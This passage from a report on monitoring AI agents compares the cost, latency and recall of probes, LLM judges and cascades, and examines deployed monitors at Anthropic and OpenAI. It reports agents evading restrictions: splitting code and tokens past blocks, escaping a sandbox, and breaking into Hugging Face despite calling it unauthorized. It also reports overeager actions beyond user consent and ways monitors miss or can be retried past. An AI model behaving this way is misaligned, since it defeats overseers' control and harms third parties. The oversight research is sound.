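The two sub-millisecond monitors are fast because the heavy computation happens before they run. The probe's time covers only the arithmetic on the activations. It excludes the model's own computation, which happens anyway, and the transfer of the activations from the GPU to the CPU.

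NEXUS takes as input a list of tool calls with their arguments, the permissions they need, and flags for sensitive or irreversible steps, but no prose. It applies nine fixed rules, searches the arguments for things like passwords, and runs a logistic regression on nine features of the plan. Its median time was measured on a set of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in text the agent receives from a document or tool. Its F1 was 0.949 on the team's main synthetic test and 0.881 on their separate NEXUS-Stress test.

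NEXUS reached an F1 of only 0.591 on AgentHarm, a public benchmark, because harmful and harmless requests there often lead to the same tool calls. Similarly, NEXUS could distinguish step A from step B only if the plan recorded whether the user had approved. So its speed is not evidence that a monitor can read an agent's reasoning in a fifth of a millisecond.

The timings don't include an embedding scorer, but a rough estimate is possible. A Transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. An encoder with 149 million parameters, the size of the one Wei and colleagues fine-tuned, would need about 150 billion operations for a 500-token step. Hardware that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would take 15 milliseconds per step, or 0.6 seconds over 40 steps. Comparing the resulting vector with those of 40 reference texts would add a negligible 16,000 or so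 multiplications if each vector has 400 numbers.

A fine-tuned classifier built on the same encoder would take about the same time, since its classification head is also tiny. If this estimate is roughly right, speed is a reason to prefer either of them to an LLM judge, but not to prefer an embedding scorer to a classifier.

An LLM judge's delay depends heavily on how much text it writes. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the monitored model took 4.91 seconds on average to generate a trace, and monitoring with gpt-oss-120b lengthened the process by 29%. GLM-4.5V took a tenth as long as gpt-oss-120b, although it needed more hardware. Zhang and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-120b's delay to the reasoning it writes before its verdict. Writing this reasoning takes time because a model has to generate tokens one after another, whereas it can process the tokens of its prompt together.

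GLM-4.5V, the faster monitor, also performed better. On one set of picture questions, it caught 95% of the hijacked traces at a false-positive rate of about 5%, compared with 60% for gpt-oss-120b. GLM-4.5V had the advantage of being able to check the reasoning against the picture, which gpt-oss-120b could not do.

The extra hardware can be a bigger problem than the delay. The monitored model ran on one GPU. Adding gpt-oss-120b raised the total to three, and adding GLM-4.5V raised it to five. The timings come from running one trace at a time, which leaves the monitor idle while the agent writes. A judge that works for 1.42 seconds out of every 6.33 could in principle serve about four such agents, as long as their requests didn't arrive together.

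### Rereading the history

A judge that receives the whole history at each step reads the early steps again and again. If every step has *L* tokens, the judge reads *L* tokens at step 1, 2*L* at step 2 and so on, so over *n* steps it reads

*L* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

A judge that rereads the run so far at every step would read 410,000 tokens over 40 steps of 500 tokens each, compared with 20,000 if it read each step once. The total grows with the square of the run's length, so an 80-step run would take about 1.6 million tokens.

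Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a general formula for the cost of monitoring one run:

cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × samples per verdict × tokens written).

The developer can reduce the first term by giving the judge less text or calling it less often. The second term depends on how much the judge writes and whether the system averages several verdicts. Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples for most of their judges.

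The tests by Xu and colleagues show how giving a judge less text can affect detection. Each judge received the task, the files and one of three amounts of the agent's run, and called the model once per run. The AUROC figures are averages over three agents.

| Judge | Part of the run | Tokens per run | Seconds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Final answer | 1,160 | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last 30% | 2,700 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
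| GPT-4o-mini | Everything | 4,960 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Final answer | 1,160 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Last 30% | 2,930 | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Everything | 5,540 | 3.11 | 0.83 |

Giving the judges the full run instead of the last 30% nearly doubled the tokens and improved neither judge. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the full run than with the final answer alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that tool errors and abandoned drafts distracted the judges. Their task suits a short window, though, because evidence that a final report is false tends to come late in the run. A short window could miss the user's approval of a database change, which could come at any point.

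In the misuse benchmark, reading the history was clearly worth the money. Pramod and colleagues compared a judge that reads only the agent's current message with one that reads everything so far, both asked about the agent's current action. The benchmark covers prompt injections and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With the false-positive rate capped at 10%, reading the history reduced the share of decomposition attacks missed from 22% to 6%, and of injections missed from 18.5% to 0.3%. These rates are for whole runs, and the same model, Gemma 4 26B, generated and judged the transcripts.

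Prompt caching makes the full history much cheaper to use. A Transformer computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it reads. The system can store these and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. In the 40-step run, the judge then has to process only 20,000 tokens and can take the other 390,000 from the cache. Providers typically charge less for cached tokens. If they charged a tenth of the normal price, the run would cost as much as 59,000 ordinary tokens instead of 410,000.

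Caching doesn't reduce the work of generating the judge's output, and the judge must still relate each new token to everything before it, so very long histories remain slower than short ones. Caching need not change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues' detector, InertiaGuard, repeatedly asks the monitored model for its current answer as the trace grows, reusing stored keys and values. They found that this reuse altered the probabilities only by rounding error.

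The cache covers only the identical text at the start of the two prompts, so the developer should put the policy first, then the history in order, and the question about the current step last. A prompt that opens with the current step, or with a summary that changes every time, gets no benefit.

This can make a short window more expensive than the full history. Suppose the judge reads the current step and the five before it. Over 40 steps, it reads 112,500 tokens, about a quarter of the full amount. But the window starts at a different place each time, so the cache covers little beyond the policy. At the assumed discount, the window would cost nearly twice as much as the full history, and it might leave out the user's approval.

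### What a judge's reasoning buys

Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict makes it write ten to a hundred times as many tokens, according to Pramod and colleagues. Their results suggest that the improvement can be small. The table compares six of their 17 monitor configurations, all with Gemma 4 26B as the judge. "In time" is the share of harmful runs in which the judge's first flag fell within the harm window. This window lasts from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. A dash means that no threshold kept the false-positive rate at or below 10%.

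| What the judge does | Decomposition, AUROC | Decomposition, in time | Injection, AUROC | Injection, in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the action in the current message alone | 0.904 | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Reads the history, rates the agent's action | 0.952 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Quotes suspicious passages, then rates the quotes | 0.953 | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |
| Reads the history, rates the intent of the requests | 0.960 | 17% | 0.521 | – |
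| Reads user and tool messages, looks for a harmful goal | 0.945 | 14% | 0.511 | – |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 26% | 0.585 | 0% |

On decomposition attacks, the extra reasoning raised AUROC by only 0.013 and recall at the 10% limit from 94.4% to 94.9%. It improved timing more, nearly doubling the share of first flags that fell within the window. On injections, it raised AUROC from chance to slightly above, which is still useless in practice.

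Changing the judge's question helped far more. When the judge with the full history rated the agent's current action instead of the intent of the requests, its AUROC on injections rose from 0.521 to 0.985. This version also cost less because it ran only after the agent's messages, not after every user or tool message. A developer with a limited budget should probably try rewording the question before paying for longer reasoning.

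Comparing one pair of prompts on one model can't show how much reasoning helps in general. OpenAI's study, described in the previous section, found that monitors with built-in reasoning improved as they reasoned for longer, and a complicated trace may require more reasoning than these transcripts did. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of decomposition attacks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

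Using a smaller judge also saves money, but how well it detects attacks depends on the kind of attack. Among the Qwen3.5 models tested, even the one with two billion parameters kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the main set of decomposition attacks when it read the history. On injections, the AUROC of the judge that rated the agent's action fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with two billion. A developer who tested a small judge only on decomposition attacks would miss this drop.

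### Cascades

A cascade limits the judge to the steps that a cheaper first stage passes on. If the first stage takes *d*₁, the judge takes *d*₂ and the first stage passes on a share *e* of the steps, the expected delay per step is

*d*₁ + *e* × *d*₂.

The cascade's average delay is less than the judge's own whenever *e* is below 1 − *d*₁/*d*₂. With a 15-millisecond encoder in front of a 1.2-second judge, that threshold is 98.75%, so almost any cascade of this kind is faster than the judge alone, but how much faster depends on *e*. Sarkar's cascade, which sent 89% of the original promotions to its judge, could have saved at most 11% of the judge's time.

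Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use a cascade to protect agents from prompt injection. Its stages look at progressively more of the meaning:

1. A classifier checks the sequence of tool calls and where each argument came from, such as the user's message or an email from a stranger. It learns which patterns are normal from earlier legitimate runs, and allows the action, blocks it or calls it ambiguous.
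2. For ambiguous actions, a fixed check looks at sensitive values, such as the address that will receive a file. It allows the action if the values are on an approved list and came from a trusted source.
3. An LLM judge compares whatever remains with the user's request.

On two public test suites, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of the legitimate runs. Its judge receives only the actions that the first two stages leave undecided, so the expected delay has a third term: *d*₁ + *e*₁*d*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂*d*₃, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares that those stages pass on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a two-stage classifier.

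A cascade can't catch a violation that its first stage approves. If the first stage sends a share *r*₁ of the violations to the judge, and the judge catches a share *r*₂ of those, overall recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂, which can never exceed *r*₁. If an early stage can also block actions by itself, as Agent-Sentry's can, the judge has no chance to release legitimate actions that the early stage blocked.

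The next table shows this calculation for the 40-step run, using illustrative numbers. One step in 1,000 is a violation, the first stage takes 0.2 milliseconds, and the judge takes 1.2 seconds and catches 95% of the violations it receives.

| Arrangement | Steps the judge reads | Added delay per run | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100% | 48 s | 95% |
| First stage passes on 99% of violations and 20% of acceptable steps | 20% | 9.6 s | 94% |
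| First stage passes on 90% of violations and 1% of acceptable steps | 1.1% | 0.5 s | 86% |

Because violations are rare, nearly everything the judge reads is a false alarm from the first stage, and *e* nearly equals the first stage's false-positive rate. The setting in the middle row removes four-fifths of the delay and lowers recall by one point. The setting in the last row removes nearly all of the delay but lowers recall by nine points, which is a poor tradeoff if the violations are serious.

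Averages also don't show what delay a user would notice. If escalations are independent, about 35% of runs in the last row would contain at least one 1.2-second pause, and the rest would contain no noticeable pause.

The recall in such a table holds only for text similar to the test data. Sarkar's cascade, for example, failed on altered promotions. The judge can look for this problem without slowing the agent by checking a random sample of the first stage's approvals after the run.

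### When waiting is worth it

Waiting is worthwhile when stopping an action beforehand prevents harm that a later correction could not undo. Let *H* be the cost of that harm, *p* the chance that the step is a violation, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. If the wait costs *w* and each false alarm costs *c*, the agent should wait when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*.

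Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 is a violation, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. If the wait costs one cent and a false alarm costs $2, the right-hand side is about 3 cents, and waiting is worthwhile when *H* exceeds about $33. *H* would usually be above that for sending a confidential file to a stranger, but not for editing a draft nobody else has seen. In practice *p* and *H* are hard to estimate, but the formula still shows which quantities matter.

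False alarms account for two-thirds of the cost in this example, and they can also cause most of the delay. With a 1% false-positive rate, a 40-step run produces 0.4 false alarms on average. If each one stops the agent for a five-minute human review, the expected delay is two minutes per run, compared with 48 seconds for the judge itself. Lowering the false-positive rate would therefore help more than using a faster judge.

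An interruption can also save time. In *MCAIR*, a high risk score from the probe makes the agent stop and check whether it has obtained the evidence it needs. On tasks designed to be impossible, this reduced the average running time by 27% for one agent and 18% for another, because the agents gave up sooner or wrote shorter reports. The timing comparison did not include tasks that an agent can complete, where a false alarm would add an unnecessary check.

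Whether the agent should wait also depends on how quickly harm follows its first sign. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the harm window for injections is a median of two messages long, typically the message in which the agent commits to the action and the tool call that carries it out. A monitor that lags by even one step would usually be too late, so the agent has to wait for it. For decomposition attacks the median is ten messages, which leaves time for a parallel monitor or even a quick review by a person.

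A long window is not entirely safe, however. In one of the benchmark's transcripts, the agent agrees at message 25 to send a phishing email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. It begins sending the emails at message 32 and passes the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A reviewer who stepped in at message 50 would prevent that transfer, but the agent would already have collected passwords. Delayed review suits harm that builds up over a run only if the early parts of that harm are minor or reversible.

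The right response to a flag also depends on its timing. Most of the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag may interrupt legitimate work if it blocks the agent, but it gives a reviewer more time if it only sends an alert.

Reviewing an agent's actions after they run is still useful for finding problems that no single step reveals, such as a gradual drop in the quality of its work. OpenAI does this for its own agents. The UK AI Security Institute has found that such review is much cheaper than checking actions before they run, but gives weaker guarantees.

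Most developers will probably want the agent to wait only at some steps. The database agent could read records while a judge scores its reasoning in parallel, but wait for a verdict before any command that changes or sends data. If 3 of its 40 steps run such commands, a 1.2-second judge adds at most 3.6 seconds at those steps, compared with 48 seconds if the agent waited at every step.

The agent should not decide which actions count as irreversible, since a mistaken or dishonest agent could label a deletion as harmless and avoid the check. A fixed list of tools whose actions count as irreversible is safer, although the same tool's effects can be reversible in one case and not in another. For example, a wrong change to a customer's address is easy to undo from a backup until the warehouse has sent a parcel there.

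## What deployed systems report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitors they run on coding agents in everyday use. They made opposite choices about whether the agent waits for the monitor's verdict and whether the monitor reads the agent's reasoning.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before an action runs | After a session ends |
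| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The whole session, including reasoning and tool results |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| After a flag | Blocks the action and tells the agent why | Alerts staff |

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve commands and changes to files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users approved 93% of these requests, and the company worried that people had stopped paying close attention to them. Auto mode hands the decisions to a monitor. Anthropic calls it a classifier, but it is a general model with a prompt, so it works as an LLM judge does. An action passes through up to four checks:

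1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with narrow exceptions that the user has set.
2. The system also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control.
3. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, Sonnet 4.6 gives a one-token verdict. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
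4. If that verdict is to block, Sonnet 4.6 reads the same input again, reasons about it and gives the final verdict.

Only the last instruction differs between the two calls to Sonnet 4.6, so the second call takes almost all of its input from the cache.

The prompt contains more than 20 default rules, including rules against mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to a service the user never named. Users can change these rules and list the systems they trust. Under the prompt, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

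Anthropic tested the monitor on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real "overeager" actions and on synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions (10,000), false-positive rate | Overeager actions (52), false-negative rate | Synthetic leaks (1,000), false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
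| One-token verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second call cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first call had correctly flagged.

The 17% figure corresponds to nine missed overeager actions out of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs.

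The interval covers only chance variation, not the uncertainty from how Anthropic found the 52 actions. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and they might be harder for the classifier to detect too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The rule about production records poses the same problem, because the monitor has to check that the user's approval covers the specific change. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

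If 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier were overeager, only about one block in six would be correct. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

This arrangement also lets the agent try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three versions of a forbidden action would get at least one through 43% of the time. The classifier's errors are probably not independent, and it may well block all three for the same reason. Even so, a miss rate per action understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

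### Why auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input because a message such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" could mislead the classifier. Anthropic also removes tool results, since a web page or file can contain malicious instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

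For the database agent, the classifier would receive only the conversation and the update command, whether the agent wrote step A, where it claims the user's approval, or step B, where it admits that there is none. The false claim in step A therefore has no effect. The classifier also doesn't receive the admission in step B, but that matters little here because the conversation already shows that nobody approved the change. Ignoring the reasoning would matter more with a rule about motives, such as "don't cheat on tests".

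Permission is harder to check when an agent hands work to a subagent, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handoff, while the original conversation is still available. It checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back.

Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input lowered performance on the overeager actions. Giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these versions, and with 52 test actions, a difference of two or three actions could easily be chance. Anthropic also added the messages and tool results together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of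 the agent's reasoning.

The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which GPT-4o caught much more test-cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning. The kind of misbehaviour may explain the difference. Their agent often wrote openly about cheating, whereas an overeager agent is trying to help, so its reasoning is more likely to justify its actions than to admit wrongdoing. Anthropic notes that these cases involve no hostile reasoning.

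Anthropic doesn't present this as a general argument against reading the reasoning, and calls the two methods complementary. A check on actions can stop a model that hides its intentions, and a reasoning monitor can catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a harmful plan.

Removing tool results also hides information the classifier may need. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier some more context without relying on the agent to describe it. The system now checks directly whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The database agent's developer could do something similar with a log of approvals that the agent can't edit.

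### How auto mode compares with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August. An October update extended this to most Claude apps on those plans. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. Partway through, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%.

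Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

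Testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about, so a developer with a live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many distinct commands it used. If it reused a few of them, the 1,053 trials would be weaker evidence about the classifier than trials of 1,053 different commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier raised false alarms.

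Real users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the same article. Most of those requests are presumably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The decline over a session is better evidence that they tire of the requests.

Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. For example, if each mode had 1,000 sessions, including six with such harm, the modes would be equally dangerous. But the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4% if the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful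 ones. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work.

Two outside groups tested the system at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared.

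Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about the equivalent monitor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without the monitor and 5.83% with it.

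The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that an outside researcher later bypassed auto mode and that, in his paraphrase, Anthropic called the mode a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

### OpenAI's review of finished sessions

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026, and Tarre (2026) summarises the company's account in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads everything in a session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people for review. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

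OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

Field data can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting suspicious code into smaller steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents less common but didn't eliminate them.

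The data are much less useful for estimating what the monitor misses, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure the false-negative rate confidently on real traffic. It reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. But employees probably notice the most conspicuous incidents, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Even if the reported incidents were typical, a small number would prove little. With 20 incidents, for example, a monitor that missed 14% of violations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging them all.

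Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would avoid this bias, but violations are too rare for this to be practical. If 1 unflagged session in 10,000 contained a missed violation, a reviewer would have to read an average of 10,000 sessions to find one. Developers therefore insert known violations, but these again may not be realistic. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which agents sabotage code, but the company concedes that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

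The lack of top-severity alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. There would be none if no agent had schemed or if the monitor had missed every case.

### Whether a model should monitor its own kind

The monitor often comes from the same family of models as the agent. When Marcus Williams, who works on OpenAI's monitoring system, announced it online, a reader objected that developers monitor AI models because they don't fully trust them. The reader added that if the latest model started to scheme, it might not report itself.

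Williams agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. On balance, he still favored relying mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the misalignment OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. He added that OpenAI ran several monitors on each session, including older models.

This reply is good for overeager agents. A model that bends rules to finish its task has no obvious reason to let violations pass when its task is to find them, and stronger monitors tend to detect more. The reply is weaker on scheming, because OpenAI's evidence that its agents don't scheme comes partly from these same monitors. The UK AI Security Institute also worries that related models can share blind spots, which would make them miss the same things without colluding. Using older OpenAI models as monitors only partly solves this,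 since they may have similar training. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, but OpenAI would have to let it read confidential code.

Another reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. Williams answered that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. OpenAI's models seemed easy to monitor and unable to control their reasoning, so he expected the monitor to detect the planning. This argument was reasonable in March but is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over its reasoning.

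### From later review to intervention

By July, OpenAI had found that reviewing finished sessions was not enough for agents that work for hours or days. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model that the company was using internally. The model was told to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

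OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the session as it runs for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It evaluates the whole sequence of actions because each one may look acceptable by itself, as with the split token. Auto mode can also use earlier tool calls as context, but it evaluates the next action rather than the whole sequence.

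To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no counts. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, which makes the comparison less exact. One of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. Its low rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the danger of the action.

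A much more serious failure happened that same month, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations. The 99.9% coverage figure was for coding sessions, so it did not measure coverage of research work like this.

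The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then continued because of the goal. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that OpenAI used hindsight to improve recall on these kinds of behaviour for its retrospective reviews. If the current system includes those improvements, the claim shows only that the system would recognise this incident now that OpenAI has studied it. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period.

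OpenAI made several changes in August:

- It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers every use with tools.
- The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after it finds something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the people it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

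These limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause. In July, that would have been fast enough to stop the agents before they took any data from Hugging Face's production servers, if they had been detected early. The technical report's timeline shows about 60 hours between their first message on an improvised message board, which they had rebuilt after an earlier cleanup, and their first extraction of data from those servers. An hour would have been too slow after that, because the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the board within 26 minutes of the extraction. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns, which would avoid the delay but make each false alarm more disruptive.

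Detection was one weakness, and understanding what had been detected was another. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. People can overlook a monitor's alert in the same way.

Staff also need to understand the alert quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, an outside investigator, found AI-written analysis of the agents' records often wrong or missing key details. Fortune takes this as a sign that monitoring the agents' reasoning may not work well. But explaining a long, complicated attack is harder than detecting that something is wrong, so the criticism applies more to the explanations than to the flags. Poor explanations would still hinder someone who has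 30 minutes to decide whether to stop an experiment.

### Using both kinds of check

OpenAI also has a system much closer to Claude Code's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that approves or denies actions outside the agent's sandbox before they run. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven of them. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

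The denial rate in this snapshot is 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so rates from two companies are comparable only if both count the same actions. Detection rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and Claude Code's classifier caught 83% of real ones, but the difference could come from the monitors or from how hard the actions were to judge.

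Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. To address this risk, they recommend reasoning monitors, among other methods. Both companies therefore see checks on actions and checks on reasoning as separate layers. A developer could have one monitor decide whether to allow each database update, using only the conversation and the command, and have another read the full reasoning for signs of a hidden plan.

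The second layer depends on the reasoning staying informative, and companies can accidentally make it less so. OpenAI has disclosed that it mistakenly graded the reasoning of some models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough such pressure would make reasoning less informative. This would not affect a check that never reads the reasoning.

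Neither company describes using an embedding scorer on an agent's reasoning. The nearest documented use is the production drift guard in Frias's audit, which compared instructions rather than reasoning. Some companies may use embedding scorers this way without publishing results, but these accounts provide no field evidence on how well such a monitor works.
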